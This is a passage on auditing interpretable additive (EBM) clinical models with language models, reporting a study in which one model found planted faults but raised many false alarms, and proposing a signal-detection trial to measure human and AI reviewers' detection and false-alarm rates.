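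Denain and Steinhardt cite a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that explanations of this kind fail to uncover spurious patterns the user doesn't already know about. Additive models expose a shortcut that is a separate input, such as a hospital code, but they help less when the shortcut is part of an input that people expect to have an effect. For example, seven of the eleven data scientists raised no suspicion about the spike at 38 in the age curve.

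### Language models as readers

A language model can read thousands of plots without tiring, which could help with models like the one with 4,456 terms. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, gave language models the graphs of additive models as text. EBM graphs are easy to convert because a list of ranges and heights describes each staircase-shaped curve exactly. An entry might read "age 50 to 66: +0.05, interval 0.01 to 0.09" (an invented example). *TalkToEBM*, a free package on PyPI, does the conversion, includes the confidence intervals and writes the prompt.

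The language model reads one graph at a time and then summarizes the whole, so the full model never has to fit into a single prompt. Lengerich and colleagues reported that language models could find patterns that contradict existing knowledge, suggest causes and propose repairs, giving several examples from healthcare. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) made similar claims.

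Examples from well-known datasets can't show whether a language model detects a fault from the curves or from what people have written about them. Papers and talks have long described the pattern in the pneumonia data, in which asthma appears to lower the risk, so a language model that flags asthma in a new pneumonia model may be repeating them. An easy check would be to invert the asthma curve, so that asthma raises the risk, and see whether the language model still reports the famous error. Planting a fault that nobody has published is a stronger test.

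Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, did this with GPT-6 Astra, a much newer language model than those available in 2023. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models of death or disability, including two EBMs. From each model they made three faulty copies:

- One predicted too low a risk for a particular group of patients, by 1.0 in log-odds.
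- One reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age or unconsciousness.
- One had a sudden step of 1.0, up or down, at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

Astra didn't see any plots, but it could write code that sent invented patients to the model and returned their scores. For an additive model without heat maps, changing one input at a time recovers each curve exactly, apart from its height. The EBMs also contained up to ten heat maps, so Astra had to vary some inputs together.

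Astra examined each of the 32 models three times. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 attempts on the faulty copies, or 96%. The three attempts on a model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. Astra missed only the smallest of the reversed effects, which had an average size of 0.29 in the original model. The planted steps were large (a step of 1.0 is bigger than the entire range of the age curve in the pneumonia model), so the test shows little about faults of the size a reviewer of that model would have to find.

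The instructions also described the three kinds of problem, though they didn't mention that anyone had planted faults. A conventional program Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds found all 24. The program had a list of the established risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. Neither test shows what would happen with a kind of fault nobody had anticipated.

### The false alarms in the same test

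Astra reported 1,132 problems in the 96 attempts, with more per attempt for the original models (17.3) than for the faulty copies (10.0). It reported 22.5 per attempt for EBMs and 1.5 for logistic regressions. Most reports were of steps, and an EBM's curves are made of steps, so many reports described how the software draws curves.

Liu and Yang's program could check 1,089 of the reports against the models. Of these, 60% failed under rules set in advance, mainly because the effect was smaller than the required 0.25. When the researchers re-examined the failures, they found that most described something the model did, on average or for some patients. But for 164 reports, or 15% of those checked, they couldn't find the reported problem in the model at all.

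The order of the list was more useful than its length. Someone who followed up only the first problem listed, and only if it passed the program's check, would have found the planted fault in 68 of the 72 attempts on faulty copies (94%) and followed up a problem in 6 of the 24 attempts on the original models (25%). Those six may not be false alarms, because the original models learned from real records and could contain faults of their own.

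Astra was much worse at telling new medical knowledge from noise. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the original models, such as two conditions that together raise the risk by more than their separate effects. Liu and Yang tested these relationships on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Astra's own estimates only weakly predicted which relationships would hold up. It had described the models accurately, but much of what flexible models learn beyond the well-known risk factors is noise, even when there is a plausible medical reason for it.

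Astra could not have found the planted faults from memory, because they were new. It could have used memory for the list of relationships, since the stroke trial is public and researchers have analysed it many times. The study also covers only one language model and one set of patients.

### A trial that counts both kinds of error

None of these studies measures how often doctors or engineers detect a fault in an additive model and how often they raise a false alarm. A trial could do this by keeping the inputs of real patients and generating the outcomes from chosen curves, as Chang and colleagues did when they compared fitting methods. The researchers would then know the true curves, so any bump that appeared only in the trained model's curves would be an error.

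The researchers would plant faults in half of the models, mostly by corrupting the data before training. They could fill in missing values with averages, delete a range of values or leak the label, and vary the size of the resulting error from 0.1 to 1.0 in log-odds. Some models should also contain surprising patterns that are true, so that a reader can't score well by objecting to everything unusual. The readers would be people who might review such a model at work. They would know what the model is for, but not how many faults or what kinds to expect.

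For each plot, the reader would answer three questions, without being able to go back:

1. Does any part of this plot look unusual? Mark it.
2. Would it be a problem for the intended use?
3. What do you think caused it, and how sure are you?

A reader who doesn't mark a planted fault hasn't seen it. One who marks it but answers no to question 2 has seen it but hasn't recognised it as a fault. If a reader confidently answers question 3 about a bump that is known to be noise, the explanation is invented. The researchers could also show half of the readers a curve upside down. If 70% of each group said that their version made medical sense, the readers' explanations would be no evidence that the curve was right.

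The detection rate $H$ is the share of faulty plots that a reader reports as a problem, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound plots that the reader reports. Psychologists combine the two into

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A reader who reports faulty and sound plots equally often scores 0. Suppose two readers each look at 100 plots, of which 10 are faulty:

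| Reader | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 8 | 54 |
| Selective | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 5 | 9 |

The suspicious reader finds more faults but is worse at telling faulty plots from sound ones. A hospital might still prefer that reader if a missed fault could kill someone and checking a false alarm takes ten minutes.

The trial should randomly assign readers to different tools, such as curves alone, curves with histograms and error bands, or a language model's list of suspected problems. One group should get only the data, the model and its test scores, with no ready-made plots. If each reader saw just one faulty model, the researchers would need nearly 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 60% in the share who notice the fault. Giving each reader several models would reduce that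 number, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Finally, the readers could edit the curves they objected to. The researchers know the true curves, so they could measure whether each edit moved the model closer to them or further away.
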